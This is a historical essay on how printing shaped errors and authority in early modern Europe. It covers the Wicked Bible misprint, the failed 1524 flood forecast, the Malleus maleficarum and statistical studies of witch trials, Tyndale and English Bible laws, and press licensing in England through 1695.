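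Benedict is more convincing about what people at the time could distinguish, but Cavanaugh's warning still applies to anyone who tries to calculate how much of a war was religious. The historian Konrad Repgen, whom Benedict discusses, proposed classifying wars by the reasons rulers gave publicly, since these are easier to establish than motives. But rulers could hide religious aims as well as invent them. Charles V announced in 1546 that he was punishing two princes for breaking the peace, but privately told his sister that he wanted to drive back Protestantism.

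Printing did not necessarily cause the French wars, even if they were religious. The Hussites had fought over religion in the 1420s without a press. Rubin's estimates concern whether cities with presses became Protestant, not whether they went to war. Benedict puts more weight on organisation. French Reformed churches raised money and soldiers through their own network, some Catholic brotherhoods armed their members, and foreign rulers sent troops to help their fellow believers. He thinks the Huguenots would almost certainly have lost several of the wars without the five expeditions from the Reformed rulers of the Palatinate.

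The church had crushed or contained earlier movements, as Becker and colleagues describe. Printing most plausibly contributed to the wars indirectly, by helping Protestantism grow too large to suppress in the same way. Once two large churches claimed the same kingdom, a weak king or a disputed succession could set them fighting.

Catholic printing may also have contributed to the violence in France. Calvinists in the Netherlands smashed images as they had in France, but ordinary Catholics there did not respond with comparable violence. Judith Pollmann, a historian of the Netherlands whose work Benedict uses, notes that French Catholic clergy began publishing attacks on Protestant doctrine in the vernacular much earlier than Dutch clergy did, which may have made lay Catholics in France more hostile. But the French also had a stronger tradition of linking their kingdom's welfare to its freedom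 from heresy, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from books.

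## Three printed errors and how long they lasted

Three cases show how print dealt with plain mistakes. They are clearer than the quarrel over the Lord's Supper, because nobody at Marburg could prove a rival reading of "This is my body" wrong. In 1631 the king's printer in London dropped a word from the Ten Commandments. In the years before 1524, astrologers forecast a great flood for that year. From 1487, printers kept issuing a manual that taught judges to convict people of an impossible crime, witchcraft in league with the devil. The misprint came to court within about a year, and the forecast failed when no flood came in 1524. European courts went on trying people as witches for more than two centuries after the manual first appeared.

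### The missing "not"

Robert Barker was King's Printer, a profitable post that included printing Bibles. In 1631 his shop issued a Bible about the size of a modern paperback, in which Exodus 20:14 read "Thou shalt commit adultery." In some copies, Deuteronomy 5:24 referred to God's "great asse" instead of his "greatnesse". Henry Stevens, an American book dealer, nicknamed the edition the Wicked Bible in 1855, when he showed a copy to the Society of Antiquaries in London. Until then, most people had thought the edition was a myth, according to Jones's *The Wicked Bible*.

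A scribe who skipped a word spoiled one copy and any later copies made from it. Barker's compositor left three letters out of a page of type, and every sheet printed from that page had the same gap. Eisenstein and Johns disagreed about whether print made texts reliable, but it certainly made this mistake uniform, and therefore easier to deal with. Anyone who found the fault in one copy knew which line to check in the others. He could compare it with an older Bible, and he had almost certainly heard the commandment in church. The authorities also knew whom to summon, because only one shop had printed the edition.

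Someone had to notice the error before the authorities could act on it. The printers complained that one man's malice had started the case against them. The Bishop of London answered that he had done nothing until his footman bought a copy and brought it into the house, according to court reports transcribed in Mere Inkling's *Damnable Typos & the Bible*. The bishop told the king, and Barker and his partners had to appear before the High Commission, a church court that enforced religious conformity and regulated printing, marriage and the behaviour of the clergy (Stedman, *Uncommon Justice*, 2024). The court's authority was at its height around 1630.

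Barker blamed his workmen. The Archbishop of Canterbury replied that printers had once employed "grave and learned men" as correctors, but now boys set the type and the correctors were unlearned. He was worried about trade, because English Bibles printed in Amsterdam had better paper and type and cost eighteen pence less. He also said that Catholics never let a wrong letter into their psalters, though Rome had withdrawn its own faulty Vulgate of 1590. Moseley, in *‘Not’ Funny?*, concludes that the authorities were more embarrassed than enraged, and thought more about prestige and competition than about spiritual danger. The sources don't mention anyone who took the verse as permission.

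The court fined the printers £300. Jones considers this modest, though the royalist clergyman Peter Heylyn, in a book published posthumously in 1668, described the printers as "deeply fined". The court returned the impounded copies on condition that the printers correct them before sale, and the crown later waived the fine in return for work on a new project. At least 25 copies survive. Some have very similar corrections in Exodus or Deuteronomy, which the printers may have made to satisfy the court.

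The copies were not quite identical, however. The "great asse" appears in only three known copies, all in North America. Barker's men may have caught that error and reset the line during the run, or replaced the page afterwards. Even within one edition, a buyer could not be sure that his copy matched his neighbour's.

A less conspicuous misprint lasted much longer. In Acts 6:3 the apostles tell the congregation to choose seven men "whom we may appoint" to look after the poor. A Cambridge Bible of 1638 had "whom ye may appoint", which gave the appointment to the congregation. Some people later wrongly suspected a plot. Any reader could have checked the verse against an older edition, but the sentence still made sense, so there was little reason to, and the mistake was still appearing in some Bibles as late as 1682.

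Even the missing "not" can go unnoticed if nobody is looking for it. Google Books put a copy from Rome's national library online in 2013. Quillan Taylor, who was researching the edition, recognised it as a Wicked Bible only in February 2023.

Mistakes about the Wicked Bible have lasted longer than the misprint. According to Jones, the belief that the authorities ordered every copy destroyed comes from Stevens, and the theory that a rival printer sabotaged the page dates from the late 1950s. Many accounts also wrongly place the case in Star Chamber, a more notorious royal court. Mere Inkling reproduces the correct court records, but it dates the edition to 1641 in its introduction and repeats the claim that most copies were destroyed.

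### A flood with a date

The astrologers' mistake began with an almanac that Johannes Stöffler and Jacob Pflaum published in 1499. Its nearly one thousand pages gave the positions of the sun, moon and planets up to 1531. For February 1524 it listed twenty conjunctions, in which two of these bodies appear close together in the sky, and sixteen of them fell in a "watery" sign of the zodiac. Stöffler warned that this meant change and upheaval for everything on earth, according to 藤井 (Fujii) in *1524年の「大洪水」の予言*, a study of the controversy.

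That warning was too vague to frighten many people. According to the manuscript dealer Les Enluminures, the prominent Italian astrologer Luca Gaurico made it more terrifying early in the sixteenth century by predicting a catastrophic flood, along with earthquakes, epidemics and a false prophet.

Printers spread the prediction widely. 藤井 cites a count of 59 authors across Europe who wrote at least 69 works on the conjunctions, in at least 150 editions, about 60 of them in German. A bookseller's description published by the Antiquarian Booksellers' Association of America (ABAA) gives a total of more than 160 pamphlets. These counts appear to include attempts to calm the public as well as warnings. Schoener (2007), in *‘The Flood’ of 1524*, calls the affair the first mass-media event in European history.

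*Bad Omens* (Pfeffer, 2024), an article in the magazine *History Today*, describes extensive preparations in cities including London, Rome and Vienna. It opens on the morning of 1 February 1524, when hundreds of Londoners gathered beside the Thames. Some households had stocked up on food, strengthened their doors and walls or bought boats. Those who could had moved to higher ground, while others had carried their belongings upstairs.

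Paul of Middelburg, a renowned astrologer who had taught astronomy at Padua, published a Latin book in 1523 arguing that the heavens would cause no flood. A German translation followed, "to bring consolation to the fearful". He accepted astrology but thought his colleagues used it clumsily. Worried readers therefore had experts on both sides and no easy way to choose between them until February.

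Heavy rain caused some local flooding in parts of Italy, while other parts of Europe stayed dry. Even people who knew no Latin or mathematics could see that the great flood had not come. Critics attacked astrology, and astrologers had to defend it. Eamon reports in *Astrology and Prophecy in the Renaissance* that some scholars think the failure badly damaged astrology's authority, and that some historians count it among the events that led to astrology's demise.

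If so, the decline was slow. In 1608 the astronomer Johannes Kepler drew up a horoscope for Albrecht von Wallenstein, later the emperor's leading general in the Thirty Years' War, and printers sold astrological almanacs throughout the seventeenth century. Astrology survived the failed forecast because an astrologer could admit that his colleagues had misread the planets and still believe that planets govern events.

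Astrologers could also point to looser predictions that seemed to come true. In his 1523 tract, Leonhard Reinmann forecast a general rising of peasants and common people as well as the flood, and the Peasants' War began the following summer. Peasants had been rebelling in southern Germany for generations, so this was less impressive than it looked, but a believer could easily remember the revolt and forget the flood. Schoener describes an even more flexible prediction, which no particular day could have proved wrong. Pamphlets about a conjunction of Jupiter and Saturn in 1484 had announced the coming of a "little prophet", and people later decided that this meant Luther.

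### A manual for judges

Belief in harmful magic was old, and for a long time the church restrained people who wanted to act on it. *Witch Trials* (Leeson and Russ, 2017) points out that Pope Alexander IV had to issue a canon in 1258 to prevent prosecutions for witchcraft. In the fifteenth century, scholars and inquisitors developed a more alarming theory, that witches had made pacts with the devil and joined a conspiracy against Christian society. Under this theory, a village sorceress could count as a public enemy. The theory was older than the press, but at first few people outside learned church circles knew it.

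Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar and inquisitor, applied the theory before he published it. In autumn 1484 a chaplain called him to Ravensburg, in Upper Swabia, to advise on women accused of causing strange weather and an outbreak of plague. After his investigation, two of them were executed. Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao (2024), in *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, add that the chaplain then obtained a recommendation from Rome and a better post at nearby Isny. From there he promoted a hunt that led to dozens of executions.

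Other churchmen had obstructed Kramer and criticised him for baseless persecution. He answered them with *Malleus maleficarum* ("The Hammer of Witches"), first published in Speyer in 1487. It combined a theological explanation of witchcraft with instructions for questioning and convicting suspects. It urged secular judges to take up these cases and defended torture, hearsay evidence and indefinite detention, which courts did not ordinarily allow. Jacob Sprenger, a theology professor at Cologne and the book's supposed co-author, probably wrote none of it.

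Kramer took care to make the book look official. The first edition included an endorsement from the Cologne theologians, a papal bull against witchcraft and an imperial decree. But Pope Innocent VIII had issued the bull in 1484, three years before the book came out, so it showed that he approved of action against witches, not that he had approved the *Malleus*.

Kramer wrote the *Malleus* in Latin for princes and their courts. Nuremberg's city council was consulting it by 1489. By the 1520s it was the standard work on witchcraft in Central European libraries, and authorities in Trier explicitly relied on it in the early 1580s. Some rulers later hired specialist "witch commissioners" to run their campaigns. More than 800 copies of the *Malleus* survive, three times as many as survive of the next most popular manual. Villagers probably heard its ideas mostly from preachers or in court.

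This error was therefore spread by the people whom society trusted to interpret difficult texts, not by laymen reading the Bible alone in German. Kramer did use print to get round the churchmen who had resisted him, but he did so by appealing to other authorities with more power to punish.

### How much did the editions matter?

Doten-Snitker and colleagues tested whether printing the *Malleus* helped witch trials spread. They followed 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire from 1400 to 1650, recorded the year of each city's first trial, and dropped the city from the sample after that. About a quarter of the cities ever held a trial. Their data on the *Malleus* came from a catalogue of early printed books, which lists 28 editions from nine cities.

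For each city and year, they estimated the odds of a first trial with a logistic model:

log(odds) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a factor that might matter, such as the number of recent editions or of trials nearby, and each b is its estimated effect. Adding b to the logarithm of the odds multiplies the odds by e^b. For editions printed in the previous ten years, b was 0.26, and e^0.26 is about 1.297. The odds of a first trial were 29.7 percent higher with 2.82 recent editions, which is one standard deviation above average, than with the average of 1.09.

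The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A quarter of the 553 cities, or roughly 140, held a first trial. Those trials are spread over 125,163 combinations of city and year, so the average chance in any one year was about 1 in 1,000, which gives odds of 1 to 999, or 0.00100. Raising those odds by 29.7 percent gives 0.00130, a chance of about 1.3 in 1,000. If none of the 553 cities had yet held a trial, the increase would add about one first trial every six years across the whole region. For events this rare, the odds and the chance rise by almost the same proportion. Starting from an even chance, the same increase in odds would raise the chance only from 50 to 56 percent.

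The table converts the study's main coefficients into multipliers in the same way. The model gives an 89 percent probability that the true value lies within the range in the last column. Each multiplier is for an increase of one standard deviation, except the one for free cities.

| Factor | Odds of a first trial multiplied by | 89 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| *Malleus* editions in the past ten years | 1.30 | 1.03 to 1.73 |
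| The same, giving more weight to editions printed nearby | 0.88 | 0.63 to 1.07 |
| People tried anywhere in the past ten years | 0.35 | 0.23 to 0.52 |
| The same, giving more weight to trials nearby | 3.42 | 2.53 to 4.66 |
| Number of direct trade links | 1.27 | 1.12 to 1.45 |
| Trade links to other well-connected cities | 11.8 | 1.4 to 109 |
| Free or imperial city | 4.8 | 1.8 to 12.8 |

Trials in neighbouring cities mattered much more than books. A council that had read about witches might still hesitate to start an expensive and dangerous prosecution, but it would hesitate less after the next town had held one. Links to important trading cities had the largest estimated effect, though the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be small or enormous. Self-governing cities were more likely to hold a trial, although the researchers had thought these cities might have legal experts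 who would resist Kramer's methods.

Doten-Snitker and colleagues call the association with printing "modest". They suggest it would be larger with better data, since they know where and when each edition appeared but not how many copies were printed or where those copies went.

There are stronger reasons for caution. Cities closer to a place where printers had issued the *Malleus* were no more likely to start trials. If reading the book led magistrates to prosecute, those who could get it most easily should have started sooner. The researchers reasonably reply that a book can travel far without its contents changing. But the unweighted count of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so the 29.7 percent comes from comparing years, and anything else that changed at about the same time could account for some of it.

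Printers may also have been following demand, since a witch panic was good publicity for a manual on witches. Doten-Snitker and colleagues answer that only five of the nine printing cities had trials, and that three of those five had none after 1489. This is good evidence against purely local demand but weaker evidence against demand from elsewhere. If copies travelled so easily that distance made no difference, a printer could also have been supplying distant towns that were already hunting witches.

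The dates are consistent with the *Malleus* encouraging witch hunts and with hunts encouraging new editions of the book. Printers issued it in two bursts, up to 1520 and from 1574 to 1620. The large hunt at Wiesensteig in 1562–63 came between them, when the newest edition was about forty years old. Magistrates could have used old copies, but the new editions did not set off that hunt, and its example may have encouraged printers to revive the book.

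### Churches competing for believers

Leeson and Russ instead think witch trials were a form of advertising. Many people already feared witches, so a church that prosecuted them showed that it could protect the public from Satan. Before the Reformation, the Catholic Church had little competition and could usually crush the rivals it did have. Afterwards, where Catholics and Protestants both had a chance of winning people over, each side had a reason to show its strength. Leeson and Russ compare this to American parties concentrating their campaigns on closely contested states.

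They collected records of more than 43,000 people tried for witchcraft in 21 countries between 1300 and 1850. To measure competition between Catholics and Protestants, they used records of more than 400 battles between the two. Witch trials were more intense where and when this competition was stronger. Weather, income and the strength of the state, which other researchers had blamed, were unimportant by comparison.

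The theory fits the geography of the trials well. More than half took place within 300 miles of Strasbourg, in a region that the two churches were fighting over, while Spain, Italy and Portugal largely avoided trials. The theory also fits the timing. Sixty percent of the people tried during the main period of persecution, from about 1520 to 1700, were tried between 1560 and 1630. Trials declined after the Peace of Westphalia fixed each territory's religion in 1648, which left the churches less to gain.

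The theory about local competition fits individual cities less well. Doten-Snitker and colleagues used the same records of trials and battles, and found that a city was more likely to start trials when there had been many recent battles in general, but less likely when the battles were nearby. However, the two studies differ in that one looks at a city's first trial and the other at the scale of persecution. Battles may also be a poor measure of competition at close range, because a town with an army outside its walls had to deal with that threat before holding witch trials.

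Religious competition cannot explain why Kramer was hunting witches in 1484 or why he published his manual, the *Malleus*, thirty years before Luther's theses. Printing cannot easily explain why Italy had so few trials despite its busy presses. The two explanations are compatible if the *Malleus* supplied a theory and a procedure, and religious competition later gave rulers and clergy a motive to use them.

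### The objections in print

Printers also published attacks on the trials. In 1563 Johann Weyer, physician to the Duke of Cleves, published *De praestigiis daemonum* (On the Tricks of Demons) in Basel. He accepted that the devil was real and powerful, but he argued that most of the women who confessed to witchcraft were ill or deluded. He thought they had imagined the flights and pacts they described and needed treatment and religious instruction. The book went through several editions, and the French jurist Jean Bodin thought it dangerous enough to attack at length in 1580.

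Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit who had heard the confessions of condemned prisoners, published *Cautio criminalis* (A Warning on Criminal Justice) anonymously in 1631, the same year as Barker's misprint. He attacked the trial procedure, and did not deny that witches existed either. He argued that torture made innocent people confess and name others, whom the judges then tortured. Spee also described how every kind of behaviour became evidence of guilt. A bad life counted against a woman, but so did a good one, because people said that witches always pretended to be virtuous. If she was afraid after her arrest, that suggested a guilty conscience, while calm suggested that the devil was helping her.

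Neither book stopped the trials quickly. The second burst of *Malleus* editions began eleven years after Weyer's book, and the great hunts at Trier, Würzburg and Bamberg all came after that. Spee had more influence over time, and the jurist Christian Thomasius was still using Spee's arguments against the trials in 1701. Paul of Middelburg's readers could learn whether he was right by waiting until the end of February 1524, but there was no date by which Weyer's or Spee's readers could do the same.

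### When did errors get corrected?

Judges believed they had a test for witchcraft, which was confession. How much a confession should change a judge's mind depends on a simple ratio:

odds of guilt after a confession = odds before it × (chance that a guilty person confesses ÷ chance that an innocent person confesses)

Suppose torture makes 90 percent of guilty people confess, and 90 percent of innocent people too. The ratio of the two rates is then 1, and a confession should leave the judge as uncertain as before. Courts that freely used torture treated these confessions as proof and the names given in them as leads, so one mistaken conviction could produce several more, and each seemed to confirm that the conspiracy was real.

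The three cases support the idea that errors last longest where nothing can test them, but they are too few to prove it. The *Malleus* also had learned and papal backing, and some officials built careers on it, whereas nobody wanted to defend the misprinted commandment to commit adultery. The Cambridge misprint in Acts lasted more than forty years even though checking it would have taken a minute. Astrologers kept their customers after their predictions for 1524 failed publicly. People correct an error only when they can test it, have a reason to do so, and are willing to accept the result.

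At least some claims about witches could be tested. In 1611 the Spanish inquisitor Alonso de Salazar Frías travelled through the Basque country, where large numbers of people had confessed to witchcraft. He compared their stories with those of other witnesses and had their supposed ointments and powders tested, which proved harmless. He reported finding no evidence of a single act of witchcraft. In 1614 the Inquisition's governing council adopted much stricter rules of evidence, and its courts executed almost nobody for witchcraft afterwards. Leeson and Russ would attribute Spain's small number of trials to the lack of Protestant competition. This lack of competition may also help explain why the Inquisition was free to listen to Salazar, since no rival church was ready to accuse it of protecting witches.

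## Bible reading and press control in England, 1526 to 1695

William Tyndale had the first English New Testament printed in Germany in 1526, and English bishops banned it and burned copies. Henry VIII ordered an English Bible for every parish church in 1538, but in 1543 he barred most of his subjects from reading it. His son's government lifted that ban in 1547. Later rulers worried less about who read the Bible than about the notes in its margins and the other books and pamphlets on sale. In the early 1630s, a church court also fined the king's printers for leaving one word out of a Bible.

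### Tyndale's words and More's objections

Tyndale first asked Cuthbert Tunstall, the Bishop of London, to support an English translation. Tunstall did not, and by 1524 Tyndale was in Germany. When copies of his New Testament reached England, Tunstall arranged a public burning, and the Archbishop of Canterbury called for people to buy and burn more copies, according to Religion News Service. In 1528 Tunstall gave Sir Thomas More a licence to own and read heretical books so that he could refute them in English. The argument between More and Tyndale ran to almost 2,000 pages. *The Thomas More / William Tyndale Polemic* (DeCoursey, 2010), a selection from that argument, lists in its introduction the six words that More attacked.

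| Greek word | Traditional English | Tyndale's English | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ekklesia* | church | congregation | Whether the New Testament describes an institution run by clergy |
| *presbyteros* | priest | senior, later elder | Whether ministers have sacred powers |
| *metanoia* | penance | repentance | Whether a sinner needs a priest |
| *homologia* | confession | knowledging (acknowledging) | Whether a sinner must confess to a priest |
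| *agape* | charity | love | Whether the Bible commands almsgiving or a wider love |
| *charis* | grace | favour | Little about the clergy |

Thomas More said he would have accepted an occasional "love" in place of "charity". He became convinced of Tyndale's bad faith because Tyndale made the same changes almost everywhere. Tyndale still used "priest" for Jewish priests, so More concluded that Tyndale wanted readers to think scripture never mentioned Christian ones.

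Tyndale answered that the Greek uses two different words. *Hiereus* means a Jewish priest, while *presbyteros* had meant an older man or community leader. He also argued that people had come to understand "church" as the clergy alone. The Dutch scholar Erasmus, a friend of More's, had already questioned the Latin translation of all six words.

More gave a better reply in 1532, arguing that the apostles had given old words new meanings, so earlier Greek usage could not settle what they meant. *Baptisma* had no sacred sense before Christians used it, yet nobody concluded that baptism was ordinary washing. The objection is serious, but DeCoursey points out that it does not explain why the New Testament writers distinguished *presbyteros* from *hiereus*. Tyndale's case was weaker for *homologia*, which almost always refers to declaring one's faith, not one's sins. On most of the six words, he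 had the better case as a scholar of Greek. But a reader who knew only English read a Bible with no Christian priests in it, and could not tell that a translator had made that choice.

More was willing to allow an English Bible under the bishops' control. He proposed that Catholic scholars should translate it and that every printed copy should go to the bishops, who would lend copies to people they judged serious and virtuous. When a reader died, the book would go back to the bishop. A bishop might let one man have Matthew, Mark and Luke but not John, or Ephesians but not Romans. More thought Romans too hard for almost anyone, while Tyndale called it the way into the whole of scripture. More guessed that the scheme would cost a bishop ten pounds or twenty marks. At the price of the official Bible ten years later, that sum would have bought between 20 and 26 copies for a whole diocese.

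The deeper disagreement was about how an ordinary person could know whom to believe. More argued that Christians know which books belong in the Bible only because the church told them, so the church must also have the authority to explain it. In a later book he imagined two women questioning Robert Barnes, one of Tyndale's fellow reformers. One of the women cannot read, and neither has time to study. Barnes can tell them to follow a preacher who agrees with scripture, but they cannot check which preacher does. More's answer was to trust what the faithful had long agreed on. That would not have satisfied anyone who thought the church had been wrong for centuries, but he had found a real gap in the reformers' programme.

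Tyndale claimed that scripture had one literal sense and that God would teach anyone who read it sincerely, but his practical guides were more cautious. *Encountering the Word of God in Early Tudor England* (Wooding, 2021) shows that Tyndale expected readers to accept Luther's doctrine of faith before they began. Without the right understanding of words such as "law" and "grace", he wrote, a reader of Romans would waste his effort. In 1534 he said that scripture could be "locked up" even to someone reading it, and he offered to supply the key. Like Luther, he wanted to replace the church's interpretation with a better one and did not expect readers to manage without any.

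### An English Bible in every parish

Henry VIII condemned Tyndale's translation in 1530, but promised his subjects an approved one once their behaviour showed they were ready for it. He then broke with Rome and made himself head of the English church. Tyndale died at the stake near Brussels on 6 October 1536. According to the Protestant historian John Foxe, he prayed there that God would open the king of England's eyes.

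Less than two years later Henry's government did much of what Tyndale had wanted. An order published on 5 September 1538 required the clergy to set up a large English Bible in every parish church, where parishioners could conveniently read it (Bruce, 1989, *The Open Bible in England*). The parson and the parishioners were each to pay half the cost, according to the text in anglicanism.info's *Reformation Steamroller*.

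The Great Bible, the book meant for this purpose, came out in April 1539. Miles Coverdale produced its text by revising Tyndale's. Tudor Times' *Cromwell and the English Bible* reports that Thomas Cromwell, the king's chief minister, put £800 into the printing and obtained a five-year monopoly on the profits. He set the price at ten shillings, below the 13s 4d Archbishop Cranmer thought reasonable.

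Wooding thinks the real revolution of the 1530s was that control of the Bible passed to the king. Christopher St German, one of the crown's legal writers, argued that kings could explain doubtful passages. Henry's council accepted the text of the Great Bible, which was based largely on the work of a condemned heretic, but would not yet let anyone explain it in print. The printers had put small pointing hands in the margins to direct readers to notes at the back, but the council had not approved the notes, so the Bible was printed with the hands and without the notes. The preface asked readers to be patient and to submit to the judgement of the learned where the meaning was unclear.

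Parishes were slow to buy the Great Bible. In a proclamation of May 1541, reproduced in the Tudor Society's *the coverdale bible*, the Crown complained that many towns and parishes still had no Bible and gave them until All Saints' Day, 1 November, to get one. It also told people not to read aloud during services and laymen not to argue about the text. Bishop Bonner of London had put six copies in St Paul's Cathedral for quiet reading. When people gathered to hear others read from them during services, he threatened to remove them. Seven editions appeared before publication stopped at the end of 1541, according to Cambridge University Library's *The Great Bible*.

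### The Act of 1543

In May 1543 Parliament passed the Act for the Advancement of True Religion. It banned Tyndale's translation by name, while the Great Bible, which contained much of his wording, stayed legal. Owners of the permitted translations had to cut out or blot out any notes and prefaces. Parliament's stated reason was that many of the king's subjects, "most speciallie of the lower sorte", had fallen into false opinions and quarrels through reading the Bible.

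The terms below come from Rhode Island College's *Documents on the changing status of the English Vernacular, 1500-1540* and the Alexander S. Lawson Archive, which both quote from the Act.

| Reader | What the Act allowed |
|---|---|
| Nobleman or gentleman with his own household | He could read to his family, or have a servant read to them, in his house, garden or orchard |
| Merchant with his own household | He could read to himself in private |
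| Noblewoman or gentlewoman | She could read alone, but not to others |
| Any other woman | No reading, even alone |
| Craftsman, apprentice, journeyman, farmer, labourer, or servant of yeoman's rank or below | No reading, even alone |
| Anyone reading to the public | Only with an appointment from the king or a bishop |

Anyone who read the Bible when forbidden to do so faced a month in prison. Rank mattered more than education, so a goldsmith's apprentice who read well was barred from it, while a barely literate gentleman could have it read to his whole household. The rules on reading aloud were stricter than those on reading alone, which made sense because one reader could reach a roomful of listeners.

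Reading at home was hard to detect, so the Act probably had more effect in churches and workshops. The best-known person to ignore it was Catherine Parr, Henry's sixth wife, though her case is poor evidence of what ordinary workers would have risked. Spartacus Educational's *The Act for the Advancement of the True Religion* describes how she studied scripture with her ladies, although the Act only allowed them to read it alone. Bishop Stephen Gardiner complained to Henry about her.

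Henry died in January 1547, and the first Parliament of his son, Edward VI, repealed the Act that year. The new government also issued a sermon for parish churches urging everyone to read the Bible. The sermon compared scripture to a landscape with low valleys where anyone could walk and high mountains that few could climb, and it told beginners to keep to the easy parts.

### The fight over the margins

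Edward's Catholic half-sister, Mary I, came to the throne in 1553, and many English Protestants fled abroad. Some settled in Calvin's Geneva and translated the Bible again. *The Geneva English Bible* (Daniell, 2001) describes their New Testament of 1557 as small enough for a hand or pocket, whereas the Great Bible was made for a church lectern. The complete Geneva Bible followed in 1560, with maps, illustrations and many explanatory notes. People reading it at home had the Calvinist exiles' interpretation on the same page as the text.

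At a conference with church leaders at Hampton Court in 1604, King James I reportedly called some of the Geneva Bible's notes seditious and "savoring too much of dangerous and traitorous conceits". He objected to the note on Exodus 1:19, where Hebrew midwives disobey Pharaoh's order to kill newborn boys, because it called their disobedience lawful. James had a point about that note, but the Geneva notes, much like the Bible itself, had no consistent political line. Some encouraged resistance to tyrants and others did not.

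James approved a new translation, which appeared in 1611. The translators could use marginal notes only to explain Hebrew or Greek words and to refer to related passages. They also had to keep the old church words, including "church" rather than "congregation". The King James Bible mostly uses "church", and it has "charity" in 1 Corinthians 13, where Tyndale had "love". A Protestant king's Bible thus matched More's preferences on both words, although much of the remaining wording was still Tyndale's.

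The choice between "church" and "congregation" had become less divisive by then. Wooding found that the Geneva translators also used "church", and that Thomas Paynell, a Catholic chaplain, wrote "congregation" in a 1550 book and "church" in a 1553 one. In the 1520s a bishop could treat "congregation" as a sign of heresy, but by James's reign a Bible's marginal notes were a better guide to its editors' religious views.

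Many readers missed the Geneva Bible's notes. The church historian Thomas Fuller, a royalist, wrote that "some short Exposition on the Text was much desired of the People". Hardie-Forsyth warns that later historians have quoted Fuller selectively to make him sound like a champion of the Geneva notes. But Fuller loved the King James Bible and had no reason to invent a complaint about it. *Geneva Bible History* counts eight editions, beginning in 1642, that combined the King James text with the Geneva notes. Demand for commentary had persisted after James removed it from the official Bible, and printers met that demand once press controls weakened.

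From 1538, English rulers mostly let people have the Bible but tried to control how it was explained. The main exception was the Act of 1543. The change was never complete, since James's instructions covered the choice of words as well as the notes.

### How licensing worked, and how it failed

To control explanations of scripture, the crown had to control printers. In 1557 Mary I gave a royal charter to the Stationers' Company, the guild of London's printers and booksellers. With few exceptions, only its members could print, and its officers could search premises and seize illegal books. The guild policed printing without being paid by the crown, and its members gained protection from competitors.

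Under the system that developed, a publisher took a manuscript to an official licenser, usually a clergyman working for the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London. If the licenser approved it, the publisher entered the title in the Company's register, which gave him the exclusive right to print it. The Company searched for unlicensed books, and serious offenders went before one of two royal courts, Star Chamber or the High Commission. A Star Chamber decree of 1637 tightened these rules and limited the number of master printers to twenty.

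The changes of the 1630s also made the system more fragile by giving more power to the two courts and leaving the Company with less authority over its own members. When Charles I's government lost control in 1641, nobody else was ready to take over. Unlicensed pamphlets were already appearing in London that spring, before Parliament abolished both courts in the summer.

The figures below come from Far Outliers (2023), a blog that posts extracts from history books, Clegg's *The end of censorship* (2009), and Hill's *The printing explosion 1640-1660*. George Thomason was a London bookseller who tried to buy a copy of everything published from 1640 onwards.

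| Year | Surviving titles | Titles Thomason collected |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the 1630s | just over 600 | none |
| 1640 | 848 | 22 |
| 1641 | 2,042 or 2,177 | 721 |
| 1642 | 4,188 | 2,134 |

Some of this increase could reflect Thomason's collecting, since pamphlets are easily lost and from 1641 he was saving them. But excluding every title in his collection still leaves 2,054 for 1642, more than twice the total for 1640. This overcorrects, because many of his titles also survive elsewhere, so the surge in titles was real. A count of titles doesn't measure the volume of printing, though, because it treats an eight-page pamphlet and a Bible alike. A printer who gave up large books could issue many more titles with the same press.

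Historians also disagree about what caused the surge in pamphlets. Most say it was the end of censorship, but the bibliographers D. F. McKenzie and Sheila Lambert have questioned how much difference that made, as Clegg explains. Another explanation is that there was suddenly much more news, and printers saw money in it. Braddick (2024), in *John Hammond and the Explosion of Print in 1641*, studies one London stationer who had both commercial and political reasons to publish. Demand and weak enforcement probably reinforced each other. Printing pamphlets on that scale would have been risky under the old courts, and printers would have had less reason to do it in a quiet year.

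### Milton's protest and the end of licensing

Parliament, like the king, wanted to control the press. The Stationers wanted their privileges back and petitioned for new controls in 1643. Parliament restored licensing that June, in an ordinance whose language overlaps with their petition. Como (2012), in *Print, Censorship, and Ideological Escalation in the English Civil War*, describes how one writer, Clement Walker, found the press "obstructed" and published without a licence. In February 1644 the authorities raided the printer Gregory Dexter, whose name then disappeared from title pages. Como identifies Dexter's unsigned work partly by a damaged ornament that appears in several illegal books, including the second edition of a pro-divorce tract by the poet John Milton.

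Milton published *Areopagitica*, his attack on licensing, in November 1644 without a licence. He argued that the Catholic Inquisition had invented licensing, and that it required wiser licensers than were likely to take such a tedious job. He thought bad ideas would spread by word of mouth anyway. He also thought good ideas needed opposition to test them, and was confident that truth would prevail over falsehood if both could be argued freely.

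The witch trials count against Milton's confidence that truth will win. Johann Weyer's objections had been in print for eighty years by 1644, and European courts were still executing people as witches. Milton's argument against the licensers is stronger because it depends only on censors making mistakes that are hard to correct when nobody can publish a reply. He also wanted less freedom than his reputation suggests. He would not have tolerated Catholic books, and he seems to have accepted that authors could be punished after publication.

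Parliament ignored him. After the monarchy returned in 1660, an Act of 1662 restored licensing. It lapsed from 1679 to 1685, and for good in 1695, when the House of Commons declined to renew it. The Commons' stated objections were mostly practical ones about the Stationers' monopoly, the power to search houses and the delays to imported books. The nineteenth-century historian Macaulay nevertheless thought the lapse had done more for liberty and civilisation than Magna Carta.

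Authors and printers could still go to prison for sedition or blasphemy, but the government now had to wait until a book was on sale to act. The King's Printer and the two universities kept their exclusive right to print the English Bible, but others could publish interpretations of it without prior approval. In 1696 John Toland argued in *Christianity Not Mysterious* that scripture contained nothing beyond human reason, a claim that a bishop's chaplain would have been unlikely to approve under the old licensing system.

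### Did uncontrolled printing cause the Civil War?

The war between Charles I and Parliament began in August 1642, and more titles appeared that year than in any other before the eighteenth century. In 1641 the pamphlet *Macaria* had predicted that printing would teach the common people their rights, so that nobody could oppress them. But the order of events makes it hard to treat the pamphlets as the original cause of the war.

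Charles had ruled without Parliament from 1629, raising money through unpopular means such as Ship Money, a levy for the navy that he extended to inland counties. In 1637 he imposed a new prayer book on Scotland. The Scots rebelled, and by the autumn of 1640 their army occupied northern England. Charles could not pay for the war or for peace without calling Parliament, which used the chance to dismantle his system of government. During these years English presses produced fewer than 850 titles a year. Religious texts and illegal pamphlets mattered in the quarrel with Scotland, but the surge in printing came too late to contribute to it.

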